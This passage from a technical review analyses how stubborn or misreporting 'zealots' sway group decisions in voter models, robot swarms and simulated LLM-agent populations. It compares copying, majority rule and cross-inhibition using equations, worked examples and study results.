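Antonic and colleagues set the quorum at 70% of ordinary members. Groups decided accurately when zealots were few and the sites differed clearly, and wrongly when zealots were many and the sites were similar. Between these cases was a triangular region of deadlock. The formula gives the same shape. A keeps its quorum while z is at most 0.3(1 − q), and B gets one when z is at least 0.7(1 − q). Deadlock occurs between these two straight lines, which meet at q = 1 and z = 0. At q = 0.9 with 100 ordinary robots, A keeps its quorum with up to three zealots, four to six produce deadlock, and seven or more give B the quorum.

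Nakajima and Masuda derive the takeover threshold for the special case where zealots signal at the same rate as other supporters of their option. In the notation used here, the zealots win quickly when q is at least 1/(1 + m), where m is the ratio of zealots to ordinary members. Setting g = q in the condition gk ≥ S(1 − q) gives the same threshold.

Njougouo, Tuci and colleagues (2024), in *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem*, simulated 1,000 members with q = 0.9 and zealots who promoted the worse option at the honest rate. In a well-mixed group of that size, the formula predicts a takeover at 100 zealots. They tested 32, 64, 128 and 150 zealots, and members who copied one random neighbour settled on the worse option only with 128 or more. Members of the network had unequal numbers of connections and these zealots had the fewest, which probably explains why the threshold was not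 lower.

*Breaking coexistence* (2025) similarly finds that in the plain voter model, where the options are equal, any fixed share of zealots on one side is enough to force agreement in a very large group. In models where one option can have an advantage, the share has to be large enough to overcome it.

Quality also matters when zealots promote both sites. In *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2023) modelled groups of 200 with the same number of honest-rate zealots on each side. When q was about 0.95, the weighted voter model either swung widely or stayed divided. When q was 0.5, it produced a large, stable majority for the better option.

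Njougouo and colleagues worked out how much better site A would have to be to make up for the zealots in a case where members copied slightly less reliably than in the voter model. Without zealots, 60% of the group backed A when q was 0.9. When zealots for B made up a fifth of the group, A's support fell to 10%. A's quality had to rise from 1 to about 2.08 to bring its support back to 60%.

### One zealot among fifty

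Suppose a group has 50 ordinary members and one zealot, and q = 0.9. A zealot with a gain of 1 holds about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 followers, and the other 40 ordinary members back A. Those 40 are 80% of the ordinary members but only 78% of the group once the zealot is counted. A single zealot can therefore put an 80% quorum in doubt.

The number of followers also fluctuates. In a large group with q = 0.9 and g = 1, its standard deviation is about 10, as large as its average. The zealot sometimes has no followers and sometimes more than 20. Support for A therefore rises above and falls below the quorum even when the sites and the zealot's behaviour stay the same.

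If the gain is 5, then gk = 5, which equals S(1 − q) = 50 × 0.1, so the gain is just large enough for the zealot to win over the whole group. With a gain of 4, the zealot would have about 40 followers and A would have 10 supporters.

When q = 0.5, a zealot with a gain of 1 holds about two followers. A gain of 5 gives it only about ten, and it would need a gain of 25 to win over the group. Whether the same misreporter sways a few members or decides the outcome therefore depends on how close the options are.

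| Quality ratio q | Followers of a zealot at the honest rate (g = q) | Followers at g = 1 | Followers at g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 20 | 100 |

Each number in the table is also the largest group of ordinary members that the zealot would take over completely. For example, a zealot with a gain of 5 takes over all of a group of 100 when q = 0.95, but only half of it when q = 0.9.

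### Separating inflation from stubbornness

If a zealot reports site B's quality accurately, it signals at rate q, so its gain is q and it has q/(1 − q) followers. If it lies and signals as if B were as good as A, its gain is 1 and it has 1/(1 − q) followers. Lying therefore multiplies its following by 1/q, which doubles it when q = 0.5 but increases it by only about 11% when q = 0.9.

Lying gains the zealot exactly one extra follower, whatever the value of q, as the difference between the table's second and third columns shows. When the options are nearly equal, an honest report for B is already almost as strong as a report for A, so the zealot has little room to exaggerate without exceeding the normal maximum. At q = 0.9, the other nine followers come from the zealot's refusal to change its mind.

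Inflation becomes more dangerous when a member can signal more than an honest supporter of the best site. At q = 0.9, each extra unit of gain adds ten followers, so a zealot with a gain of 5 would have 10 followers instead of 50 if every member were limited to the rate for site A.

Such a limit is less effective if both sites are mediocre. Suppose A has a quality of 0.5 on the full scale and B has 0.45. The quality ratio is still 0.9, but honest supporters of A signal at only half the maximum rate. A zealot that signals at the maximum rate has a gain of 2 and about 20 followers without exceeding the limit. Antonic and colleagues avoid this case by fixing A's quality at 1.

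The distinction also matters when comparing studies. Reina and colleagues and Njougouo and colleagues gave their zealots the honest rate, while Antonic and colleagues gave theirs the maximum. The two assumptions produce similar results at q = 0.9. At q = 0.2, however, a zealot has an average of 0.25 followers at the honest rate and 1.25 at the maximum.

### A misreporter that can change its mind

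A misreporter that listens to others gains followers only temporarily. In a large group that mostly backs A, it will probably hear A at its next update and switch. Until then, about one round on average, it persuades around g members. Including everyone those members go on to recruit, the total over the whole episode is about g/(1 − q), the same expression that gives a zealot's following at any one time. At q = 0.9 and g = 1, the misreporter gains about ten recruits in total, most of whom soon return to A, whereas a zealot has about ten followers at any one time, indefinitely.

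A misreporter who can be persuaded can still tip a close contest. In *Heterogeneous Voter Models*, Masuda, Gibert and Redner (2010) studied members who change their opinions at different rates when the options are equally good. Each member has a weight of 1/r, where r is the rate at which that member changes opinion, and an option's probability of winning is its supporters' share of the total weight. A member who updates a fifth as often as the others therefore counts as much as five of them. Masuda and colleagues note that a tiny fraction of very stubborn members can make their side's victory almost certain.

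The argument relies on a weighted average of opinions that stays constant, apart from chance, as members copy each other. It still works if members also differ in how much they signal. Each member's weight is then g/r, where g is how much they signal and r is how often they update, so signalling five times as much has the same effect as updating a fifth as often.

Suppose one member of a group of 50 backs B, the other 49 back A, and the sites are equally good. If the lone supporter behaves like everyone else, B wins 2% of the time. If it has a gain of 5 whichever site it supports, its weight is 5 out of a total of 54, and B wins about 9% of the time. B also wins about 9% of the time if the member has a gain of 1 but updates at a fifth of the usual rate. With both the higher gain and the slower updating, its weight is 25 out of 74, and B wins about 34% of the time. If the member never updates,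 its update rate r is zero, its weight is infinite, and B is certain to win. A higher gain alone can't guarantee that, because a member who can be persuaded always has some chance of switching before it has persuaded everyone else.

### Winning eventually and winning before the quorum

The follower formula gives an average balance, and a finite group fluctuates around it. When q = 0.9, for example, a zealot with a gain of 1 holds an average of 10 of 50 members. Unanimity for B is still the only state the group can't leave, so a large enough fluctuation will eventually take it there, even if B is much worse than A. The formula is therefore consistent with the earlier result that one unopposed zealot always wins. In practice, the outcome depends on whether the group reaches unanimity for B before it declares a decision and stops.

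The next table is for one zealot and 50 ordinary members at q = 0.9. In the third column, the ordinary members start evenly divided, and the group declares a decision as soon as 40 of them agree. In the last column, they all start on A and never declare a decision. These are new calculations based on the step-by-step probabilities in Nakajima and Masuda's model, with the zealot's signalling rate set to g.

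| Zealot's gain | Followers at the balance point | Chance that B reaches the quorum first | Average rounds until all 50 back B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zealot | 0 | 17% | Never |
| 0.9 (honest rate) | 9 | 27% | About 620 |
| 1 | 10 | 29% | About 520 |
| 5 | 50 | 87% | About 44 |

With a gain of 1, the zealot would need about 520 rounds to convert everyone. But a group that starts evenly divided reaches a quorum for one site or the other after only about ten rounds on average, so the eventual takeover hardly matters. Early luck in copying matters more, and it gives B, the worse site, a 17% chance of winning even without a zealot. One zealot raises that to 27%, and lying up to the normal maximum adds only about another percentage point. A gain of 5 makes B the likely winner.

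When the sites differ more in quality, the zealot would still win eventually, but almost never in time. At q = 0.5, a zealot with a gain of 1 would need almost four trillion rounds to convert 50 members who started on A. From an even start, B would reach the quorum before A in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions.

Nakajima and Masuda describe how the number of rounds until takeover grows with group size when zealots are a fixed fraction of the group. It grows logarithmically if the zealots are above the threshold and as the square root of group size if they are exactly at it. Below the threshold it grows exponentially, so zealots would in practice never take over a large group. The zealot with a gain of 5 is at the threshold when it faces 50 members at q = 0.9, and the takeover of a somewhat larger group would need many more rounds.

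A quorum can also give a misleading impression of agreement. Zakir and colleagues found that direct-switch swarms subject to outside influences often hover near an even split and reach the quorum only through brief fluctuations. The balance usually leans towards the better site, so most of these majorities are correct, but the time until one appears varies widely. If the group keeps signalling after the quorum, its majority may disappear. Larger direct-switch swarms also take longer to decide.

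An unopposed zealot is guaranteed to win eventually only if members get all their opinions from each other. If any robot can rediscover site A through its own readings, as in Zakir and colleagues' study, unanimous support for B is no longer permanent. Independent discovery then has a similar effect to a zealot for A, but it can also favour B, the worse site, if B is easier to find.

A single zealot matters much less in larger groups. Among 500 ordinary members at q = 0.9, a zealot with a gain of 1 still has about ten followers, but they make up 2% of the group, compared with 20% in the group of 50. If the group starts evenly split, B has less than a one in a million chance of being the first to reach an 80% quorum. To keep a 20% share, the zealot would need ten times the gain or nine more zealots with the same gain.

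## Why the misreporter's place in the network matters

The follower formula assumes that every member is equally likely to hear every other. Robots with short-range radios hear only the robots around them, and most people hear the same few colleagues every day. In such networks, a zealot's influence also depends on which members can hear it.

### One zealot in an endless population

Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, models an infinite population with one zealot. The members occupy the points of a regular grid, and each copies a randomly chosen nearest neighbour. The two options are equally good and start with equal support. The zealot's neighbours can change its mind, but it returns to its favoured opinion at a fixed rate. According to *Opinion dynamics*, this makes it less stubborn than the zealots in most later models, which never change their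 opinion.

The zealot eventually wins over everyone on a line, where each member has two neighbours, and on a flat grid, where each has four. In three dimensions, where each has six, the zealot's effect on a member is inversely proportional to the distance between them. Even if the zealot never changed its mind, a member right next to it would share its opinion only about 67% of the time in the long run. A member ten steps away would share it 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% without a zealot.

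The difference comes from the behaviour of random walks. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, trace an opinion back to its source. Each member copied its opinion from a random neighbour, who had copied it from another, so the trail back is a random walk. It ends if it reaches a zealot, a member that never changes its opinion. On a line or a plane, a random walk eventually visits every point, so every trail leads to the zealot. In three dimensions, a walk may never reach the zealot, and even a trail that starts right next to it gets there only about 34% of the time.

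A zealot takes extremely long to win over a plane. To halve the remaining opposition near the zealot, the elapsed time must roughly quadruple on a line, but on a plane it must be squared, so opposition that remains after 1,000 rounds would take about a million rounds to halve. Most real groups are finite, however, and in a finite group an unopposed zealot always wins eventually. *Opinion control in complex networks* (2014) notes that this also holds on networks. When the options are equally good, the zealot's position therefore affects only how long it takes to win.

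A difference in quality stops the zealot even on an endless line. Suppose members copy by the weighted voter model and everyone starts on site A except one zealot for site B. The zealot's followers form an unbroken stretch on each side of it. The last follower in each stretch hears B at rate q from one neighbour and A at rate 1 from the other, so the stretch tends to shrink. A short calculation gives its average length:

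followers on each side = g/[(1 − q)(1 − q + g)].

At q = 0.9, a zealot at the honest rate has 9 followers on each side. A gain of 5 raises that only to 9.8, and no gain can raise it above 10, because only the two adjacent members hear the zealot directly. In a large well-mixed group, the same increase in gain would raise the number of the zealot's followers from 9 to 50.

### Averaging instead of copying

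Members who hold numerical estimates can average what they hear instead of copying one neighbour. In the DeGroot model, the standard model of repeated averaging, every member replaces its estimate in each round with a weighted average of its own estimate and its neighbours'. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, gives the rule as

x(t + 1) = W x(t),

where x(t) lists the members' estimates in round t. Each row of the matrix W holds the weights that one member gives to everyone, and the weights in a row add up to 1. A stubborn member gives all its weight to itself.

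One stubborn member pulls everyone connected to it, directly or through others, to its own value. An average never lies outside the range of the numbers averaged, so the largest gap between any member and the stubborn one cannot grow. The stubborn member's neighbours close part of their gap in every round, and their own neighbours follow them. *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2020) proves this under weaker assumptions than earlier work and extends it to a version in which each member's opinion is a random yes or no.

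For example, three robots stand in a line and estimate the quality of a site whose true quality is 0.5. Robot 1 reports 1.0 and never updates. Robot 2 gives a third of its weight to each of the three robots. Robot 3 cannot hear Robot 1 and gives half its weight to Robot 2 and half to itself.

| Round | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
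| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

After the first round, both gaps shrink by a sixth every round. If Robot 1 were in the middle and the other two each gave it half their weight, their gaps would halve every round, but the final value would be the same.

The misreporter's position in the network affects the final value only if the misreporter also averages in its neighbors' values. If Robot 1 starts at 1.0 but gives half its weight to Robot 2, all three robots settle at 0.64. If the middle robot starts at 1.0 instead and also averages, they settle at 0.71.

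### Stubborn members who disagree

Acemoglu and colleagues studied stubborn members with different opinions. In their model, an ordinary member meets one neighbour at a time and moves part of the way towards that neighbour's opinion. If a member hears, directly or indirectly, from two stubborn members who disagree, its opinion never settles, although its average opinion over time does.

In one of their examples, four members form a line, with stubborn members at the ends holding 0 and 1. The opinions of the two ordinary members average 1/3 and 2/3 over the long run. Each average is the probability that a trail traced back from that member reaches the stubborn member at 1 before the one at 0. The ordinary members' opinions fluctuate because meetings happen in random order. If both members instead averaged all their neighbours' opinions in every round, they would settle at these same values.

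In a star-shaped network, every outer member is connected only to the centre. If one of two stubborn members is at the centre and the other is on the outside, everyone else adopts the central member's opinion. If both are on the outside, everyone else's opinion is, on average, halfway between theirs.

Sparse links can also confine a stubborn member's influence. Acemoglu and colleagues consider two fully connected groups joined by a single link, with one stubborn member in each. In groups of six, each stubborn member has 90% of the influence on the long-run average of any ordinary member of its group who is away from the link. In groups of 50, that rises to 98%. But in networks where ordinary members influence each other much faster than the stubborn ones influence them, nearly everyone has the same long-run average, as in a well-mixed group.

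### Zealots on hubs

Many networks have a few hubs, members with far more connections than the rest. In the voter model the listener chooses whom to copy, so a hub's neighbours often copy it before it copies one of them, as *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs* explains. *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (2017) describes a conservation law under which, when the options are equally good, a lone supporter's chance of winning over the network is proportional to its number of connections. Among 1,000 members with 16 connections on average, a supporter with 60 connections wins 0.375% of the time, and one with eight wins 0.05% of the time.

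Being a hub becomes a disadvantage if speakers choose whom to convert, because a hub's neighbours are then likely to convert it before it converts any of them. A zealot on a hub avoids this problem because nobody can convert it.

Njougouo and colleagues studied position together with a difference in quality. They simulated 1,000 members, with q = 0.9 and zealots for site B, in a scale-free network, where most members have few connections and a few have very many. Every member had at least eight connections, and the average was about 16. Half the members started on each site. They ran each setting 30 times, with up to 400,000 single-member updates per run.

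They also varied α, which they call the pooling error. A member first calculates each site's share of support among its neighbours, counting each supporter of B as 0.9 of a supporter of A. If a site's share x is above one half, the member chooses it with probability ½ + ½(2x − 1)^α. At α = 1, this probability equals x, which amounts to copying one random neighbour, as in the weighted voter model. At α = 0, the member always chooses the site with the larger share. The next table shows the results when the zealots have only eight connections.

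| Pooling error α | Chance of choosing a site with a 60% share | Ordinary members' choice without zealots | With 150 zealots for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (majority rule) | 100% | All A | All A |
| 0.5 | 72% | All A | All B |
| 1 (copying one neighbour) | 60% | All A | All B |
| 1.5 | 54% | Evenly split | Divided, with less support for A |

Majority rule protected the group because a few zealots rarely make up most of a member's neighbours. The 150 zealots held about 7.5% of the network's connections, so a member with 16 neighbours had about one zealot among them. Under majority rule, B needs nine of those 16 neighbours because A wins ties on quality. But a member that copies one neighbour at a time copies a zealot about once in every 13 updates.

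Further simulations directly compared zealots' positions in the network, using up to 16 zealots. At pooling errors of 0.5 and 1, when there were four or more zealots, more ordinary members backed B if the zealots had more connections. At a pooling error of 1.5, the group stayed almost evenly split wherever the zealots were.

Njougouo and colleagues then solved equations for scale-free networks, in which the number of members with k connections is proportional to k^(−γ). A smaller γ means more and larger hubs. They made every member with at least 60 connections a zealot and, in a separate case, made the same number of members with eight connections zealots. At γ = 2.5 and q = 0.9, the hub zealots took over the whole group for pooling errors between 0.41 and 1.10. The zealots with eight connections left the group almost entirely on A when members copied one neighbour.

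Counting connections instead of members explains most of this gap. At γ = 2.5, members with at least 60 connections make up about 5% of the group but hold about a third of its connections. The same number of zealots with eight connections each would hold less than 2%. If the one-tenth threshold for a well-mixed group is applied to connections instead of members, the hub zealots are far above it and the low-degree zealots are far below it. The comparison is rough, however, because 128 low-degree zealots tipped the simulated group while holding only about 6% of the connections.

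Hub zealots could no longer take over once γ rose above about 3.31. Njougouo and colleagues attribute this to the more even network, but there were also fewer zealots, since members with at least 60 connections make up only about 0.6% of the group at γ = 3.5. Whether hub zealots could take over also depended on quality, q, which had to be above about 0.83 at γ = 3.

Even majority rule did not fully protect the group when the network had enough large hubs. At γ = 2.5, A kept its majority, but a sizeable minority backed B. If a third of all connections lead to zealots, most of the neighbours of a member with eight neighbours will be zealots about 9% of the time, even when all its other neighbours back A.

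These zealots signalled at the honest rate, so the study measures the effects of stubbornness and position, not of inflated signals. Majority rule might fail against a zealot that signals at a higher rate. A member with seven neighbours on A and one honest-rate zealot on B chooses A. But if the member weighs signals instead of counting neighbours, a zealot with a gain above 7 would outweigh the other seven.

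### Hubs in networks of language models

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar hub effect in simulated populations of 10,000 AI agents. Two agents at a time each chose one of two words, and they succeeded if their words matched. The agents' choices followed probabilities measured from four older language models, including GPT-4o. All the agents began with the same word except a set of committed agents, who always used the other one.

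On the most unequal network, the median share of committed agents needed to tip the group was about 3% when they were placed on hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were the least connected agents. On a more even network, the figures were 6%, 13% and 15%. Hubs also interacted more often, because each interaction used a randomly chosen connection. The best-connected 2.5% of agents took part in over 12 times as many interactions as the least connected half, so their position worked partly like a higher gain. Neither word was better than the other, so there was no quality difference to help the group resist.

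Dhayalkar's results suggest the opposite. He measured how eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) revised their stated confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of revisions fell outside the range of the two opinions, which averaging cannot produce. When he simulated 10,000 agents following the measured behaviour, the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average. Making a tenth of the agents stubborn moved that average by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and mostly prevented agreement. If the agents had moved halfway towards each opinion they heard, the stubborn tenth would have closed nearly four-fifths of the gap in the same 30 rounds.

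Dhayalkar varied the network and the number of stubborn agents, but not whether those agents were at hubs, so his results do not rule out the effect that Passaro and colleagues found. His results do show that the DeGroot model can badly overestimate one stubborn agent's influence when the other agents have a strong drift of their own.

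## How the rule for answering disagreement changes the damage

In the network simulations with 150 poorly connected zealots, everyone else settled on site A under majority rule and on site B when members copied one neighbour. The two cases differed only in how ordinary members responded to what they heard. A designer can choose that response, even with no control over who exaggerates or where that member sits in the network.

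### Three responses to a contrary signal

Antonic and colleagues split the response into two steps. A member first reduces the messages it has received to a single opinion, either by picking one message at random or by taking the majority of a sample of G messages. If that opinion contradicts its own, the member either adopts it at once (direct switch) or becomes undecided (cross-inhibition). An undecided member sends no messages and adopts the next opinion it hears.

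Engineers borrowed cross-inhibition from honeybees, whose scouts send stop signals to bees dancing for rival sites. Andreagiovanni Reina, who has led much of the work on robots, says in AlphaGalileo's *Bee-inspired algorithm helps robot swarms reach consensus* that the key is "a moment of indecision".

With the same symbols as in the copying model, including z = gk/S for the zealots' signal volume per ordinary member, a randomly chosen message favours B with probability

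p_B = (qB + z)/(A + qB + z),

and favours A with probability p_A = 1 − p_B. Under direct switch, A's share changes at the rate

dA/dt = B × p_A − A × p_B.

Majority rule has the same form, but m_A and m_B replace p_A and p_B. The chance that more than half of the G messages favour B is

m_B = Σ C(G, i) × p_B^i × p_A^(G − i), summed over all i greater than G/2,

where C(G, i) is the number of ways to choose i messages out of G. If G is even and the sample is tied, the member keeps its opinion.

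Cross-inhibition needs a third share, U, for undecided members, with A + B + U = 1:

dA/dt = U × p_A − A × p_B

dB/dt = U × p_B − B × p_A.

Here no term moves a member straight from A to B. It has to hear B twice, with no message for A in between.

Suppose 50 members all back A and one zealot with a gain of 1 promotes B, so about 2% of messages come from the zealot. If members copy single messages, the zealot converts about one member per round. If they follow the majority of three messages, at least two must come from the zealot, and the first conversion takes about 18 rounds on average. With a majority of eight, at least five must come from the zealot, and the first conversion would take more than 100,000 rounds. Under cross-inhibition, the zealot makes about one member per round undecided, but 98% of the messages those members hear next favour A, so the zealot gains a convert only about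 once in 50 rounds.

Cross-inhibition and the majority of three both require two messages for B, so the zealot's success depends on the square of its share of the messages. A quiet zealot is therefore much less effective under these rules than under copying, but exaggeration increases its effect by a larger factor. Raising the gain from 1 to 5 makes the zealot convert members nearly five times as fast under copying and about 20 times as fast under either of the other two rules.

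The pause also breaks the chain of recruitment that gives a zealot g/(1 − q) followers in a copying group. Under cross-inhibition, a recruit's signals mostly make others undecided, and those members soon hear A and return to it. In a large group that mostly backs A, the equations predict that a zealot keeps about g members undecided at any time and has almost no followers, whatever the value of q. At q = 0.9 and g = 1, that is about one undecided member, compared with ten followers in a copying group.

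### Where the protection gives way

The protection holds only while most messages favour A. If the zealots are loud enough, undecided members hear B often enough to join it, and their signals then make more members undecided. Setting both cross-inhibition equations to zero shows where this starts to run away. A group that begins entirely on A goes over to B once

gk/S is greater than 1/(1 + 2q + 2√(1 + q + q²)).

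At q = 0.9, the limit under cross-inhibition is 0.164, compared with 0.1 for complete takeover under copying. The zealot with a gain of 5, which takes over all 50 members when they copy, would therefore leave about 44 of the 50 on A when they cross-inhibit.

When the options are equally good, the limit is 0.155 zealots per ordinary member, or 13.4% of the whole group. *Encouraging moderation* (Marvel, Hong and colleagues, 2012) derives the same figure for a model of ideological change in which committed believers in a new doctrine face a population holding the old one. Most people keep the old doctrine when the committed believers make up less than 13.4% of the whole population, and everyone adopts the new one above that share. On several real social networks, the change came at a lower share of believers.

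Keeping people undecided for longer does not help. Marvel and colleagues also let undecided people ignore some of what they heard, expecting this to protect the middle ground. When undecided people ignored half of what they heard, the share of committed believers needed for a takeover fell from 13.4% to about 11%. Undecided people who are harder to persuade give both sides fewer recruits, but the committed believers can keep their side going without them.

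The damage also depends on the starting point. The next table shows the results of Antonic and colleagues' equations for 100 ordinary robots at q = 0.9, with zealots for B at a gain of 1 and a quorum of 70% of the ordinary robots. The calculation leaves out chance fluctuations.

| Rule | Most zealots at which A keeps its quorum, if all start on A | Most zealots at which A reaches its quorum from an even split | Result with more zealots |
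|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one message | 3 | 3 | Deadlock with 4 to 6, B with 7 or more |
| Majority of three | 14 | 4 | B |
| Cross-inhibition | 16 | 3 | B |
| Majority of eight | 35 | 4 | B |

The last three rules protect an established majority for A much better than copying does, but they protect an evenly split group hardly any better, because they amplify whichever side is ahead. Under majority rule, the 50 robots on B signal as much as 45 supporters of A, so five zealots make the two sides' signals equal and a sixth tips the group to B. Four zealots leave a copying group split 60 to 40 in favour of A, but they send an evenly split cross-inhibiting group entirely to B.

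Under cross-inhibition, a minority can overturn a majority even if its members ignore only some contradictions. Berenbrink, Biermeier and Hahn (2024), in *Undecided State Dynamics with Stubborn Agents*, studied groups in which every supporter of one opinion ignores a contradiction with probability p. That opinion wins if p is clearly above 1 − x₁/x₂, where x₁ is its initial number of supporters and x₂ is its rival's. A side that trails by 40 to 60 can therefore win if its members ignore a little over a third of contradictions.

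### Balanced zealots and deadlock

Reina and colleagues tested copying and cross-inhibition with 100 Kilobots, small robots that move by vibrating and exchange infrared messages over about 10 cm. The robots chose between two equally good options, red and blue, and started evenly divided. In each hour-long test, half the zealots promoted red and half promoted blue.

| Rule | Zealots | Ordinary robots | What happened in the hour |
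|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 4 (2 per side) | 96 | Undecided for most of the hour, with unstable majorities |
| Copying | 20 (10 per side) | 80 | No agreement |
| Cross-inhibition | 20 (10 per side) | 80 | Quick agreement that lasted |
| Cross-inhibition | 30 (15 per side) | 70 | Large majorities that changed sides more than once |

The result with four zealots fits the exact distribution for balanced zealots in a copying group. With two zealots on each side, one option or the other has a majority of at least 80% only about a fifth of the time.

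The zealots cancelled each other out and neither colour was better, so these tests measured whether a swarm could escape deadlock, not whether it could resist a push towards the worse option. The 20 zealots that failed to stop a cross-inhibiting swarm would have been more than enough to take it over if they had all promoted the same colour, since 20% is above Marvel and colleagues' limit of 13.4%.

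Reina and colleagues calculate that cross-inhibition can escape deadlock as long as balanced zealots make up less than 40% of the whole group. The equations show where that number comes from. If the options are equally good and each side has z zealots per ordinary member, the lead of one side changes in proportion to

(U − z) × (A − B).

Undecided members mostly join the side that is ahead, which increases its lead, while the zealots pull the group back towards an even split. In a deadlock, the ordinary members divide equally into supporters of A, supporters of B and undecided. In a group of 100 with 20 zealots per side, 20 of the 60 ordinary members are therefore undecided, and the two effects cancel exactly. In a copying group, no one is ever undecided, so equal numbers of zealots on each side, however few, reduce a lead on average until it disappears.

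With 20 zealots among 100 robots, the equations predict that about 69 of the 80 ordinary robots back the winner, one or two back the loser and 10 are undecided. With 30 zealots, only about 51 of the 70 ordinary robots back the winner. That state is still stable in a very large group, but in a swarm of 100, chance can evidently overturn it within an hour.

d'Amore, Clementi and Natale (2020), in *Phase Transition of a Non-Linear Opinion Dynamics with Noisy Interactions*, proved that a limit exists when all members update at once. They studied random errors in messages, and showed that such errors have exactly the same effect as adding stubborn members. Their limit equals one stubborn member for each ordinary one, but a third of the stubborn members are permanently undecided and influence nobody. Without those, the limit is again 40%.

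Reading more messages does not always raise the share of zealots a group can withstand. In *Phase Transition of the 3-Majority Dynamics with Uniform Communication Noise*, d'Amore and Ziccardi (2021) found that a group whose members follow the majority of three messages can hold a majority only if balanced zealots make up less than a third of the whole group. A group using cross-inhibition can withstand a larger share, even though its members read only one message at a time.

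The difference seems to lie in whether a member considers its current opinion. A member that follows three random messages discards what it believed before, while a cross-inhibiting member gives up its opinion only in stages. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy, 2020) analysed members who sample two others and count their own opinion as the third vote. Its conditions put the limit for zealots split evenly between the two options at half the group. Small groups were unstable even below that limit. In a simulated group of 100 with 20 zealots per side, the ordinary members moved back and forth between about 13% and 87% support for one option.

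### Zealots, altered messages and private readings

Zakir and colleagues extended the comparison to disturbances that favour one option. They write η for their single measure of disturbance, the probability that an update does not reflect a peer's real opinion. A share η_A of the disturbed updates favours A and the rest, η_B, favours B. For copying, with A's quality set to 1, their equation is

dA/dt = (1 − η)(1 − q)AB + η(η_A × B − η_B × A).

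The first term is the advantage that A gains from its quality, and the second is the pull of the disturbance. As A approaches full support, B becomes small and the first term fades, but the disturbance keeps pulling members away. A small η can therefore hold a copying group well short of consensus. For cross-inhibition, the equations are

dA/dt = (1 − η)A(U − qB) + η(η_A × U − η_B × A)

dB/dt = (1 − η)B(qU − A) + η(η_B × U − η_A × B).

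In the simulations, copying produced a stable majority for A only when the sites differed in quality and disturbances were rare (η up to about 0.05 at q = 0.92 and about 0.1 at q = 0.82). Cross-inhibition produced a clear majority for one site or the other up to an η of about 0.4, which matches the 40% limit for zealots. When robots paused only after hearing from peers and adopted their own contrary readings at once, the limit fell to about 0.17. The pause therefore protects fully only if it applies to every source of contrary information.

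Zakir and colleagues also ran 24 trials with 50 Kilobots on a floor of red and blue tiles. The robots began evenly divided between the colours. They used either copying or cross-inhibition, with a quality ratio of 0.66 or 0.92, and the better colour covered either 50% or 30% of the floor. Occasionally, a robot ignored its peers and adopted the colour of the tile beneath it, which on the 30% floor was usually the worse option. Each combination had three trials. A trial ended when 70% of the robots favoured one colour for a minute, or after 20 minutes. The final splits followed the trends in the equations and simulations.

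The robot trials tested only private readings. The claim that zealots and altered messages have the same effect rests on equations for very large, well-mixed groups. Zakir and colleagues warn that this equivalence may hide differences in small or spatially structured swarms. For example, a zealot in one corner disturbs nearby robots far more than distant ones, whereas every robot can misread its own tile.

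Cross-inhibition was also faster under most conditions, and its decision time hardly changed as swarms grew from 50 to 250 robots. It was still better at reaching a majority with three and five options, although it deadlocked at lower levels of disturbance than with two options.

### The price of a stable decision

A cross-inhibiting group keeps whichever majority it has, even one for the worse site. If nearly everyone backs B, a member that discovers A soon hears from a B supporter, becomes undecided and returns to B. Reina and colleagues started simulated groups with a consensus on the worse option and measured how long they took to change it. Copying groups corrected the mistake quickly, but cross-inhibiting groups rarely did so in a reasonable time when the options were similar and zealots were few.

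Majority rule has the same weakness. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues modelled quality by letting supporters of the better option reconsider less often. When they reconsidered at 0.6 times the other side's rate, the better option won in a large group only if it started with more than 37.5% support. With copying, the better option almost always won, whatever its starting share.

Zakir and colleagues found that copying is usually the more accurate rule when there are no disturbances. When there are disturbances, copying tends to leave a group undecided, while cross-inhibition can lead it to a firm but wrong decision.

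Reina and colleagues argue that the second failure often does little harm, because a group is most likely to lock onto the worse option when the two are nearly equal. A bee colony that settles in a site worth 0.95 instead of 1 has lost less than one that never settles. One-sided zealots weaken this argument but don't overturn it. In the equations, the tipping point for cross-inhibition from an even split is a little over a third of S(1 − q), so the number of zealots needed grows with the difference in quality. Among 100 robots, four zealots can lock the group into a site worth 0.9, but more than 16 are needed for a site worth 0.5.

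Zakir and colleagues suggest that copying suits swarms that report to a human operator, because the operator can take a slim majority as a sign that the choice is hard or that something is wrong. Cross-inhibition suits swarms that must act quickly and without an operator, for example when choosing which part of a wildfire to fight first.

Moderate disturbance can make cross-inhibition more accurate. Reina and colleagues and Zakir and colleagues both found that as disturbance increases, the stable majority for the worse option, B, disappears before the one for the better option, A. Disturbances keep creating a few supporters of A in a group that has settled on B. Because A's supporters signal more, if enough of them appear, their numbers grow until they overturn B's majority. When the group has settled on A, the few B supporters that appear are too weak to overturn its majority.

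Solving Reina and colleagues' equations for balanced zealots at the honest rate shows how much disturbance it takes to remove the stable majority for B. When the sites differ clearly (q = 0.5), five zealots per side in a group of 100 are enough, and A then has about 92% of the group, including its zealots. When the sites are similar (q = 0.9), it takes about 15 per side, and A has only about 69%. Any further disturbance only weakens A's majority.

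The disturbance must also provide some support for A. If all the zealots promote B and nobody discovers A independently, nothing reintroduces A after the group has settled on B.

### Mixing rules within one swarm

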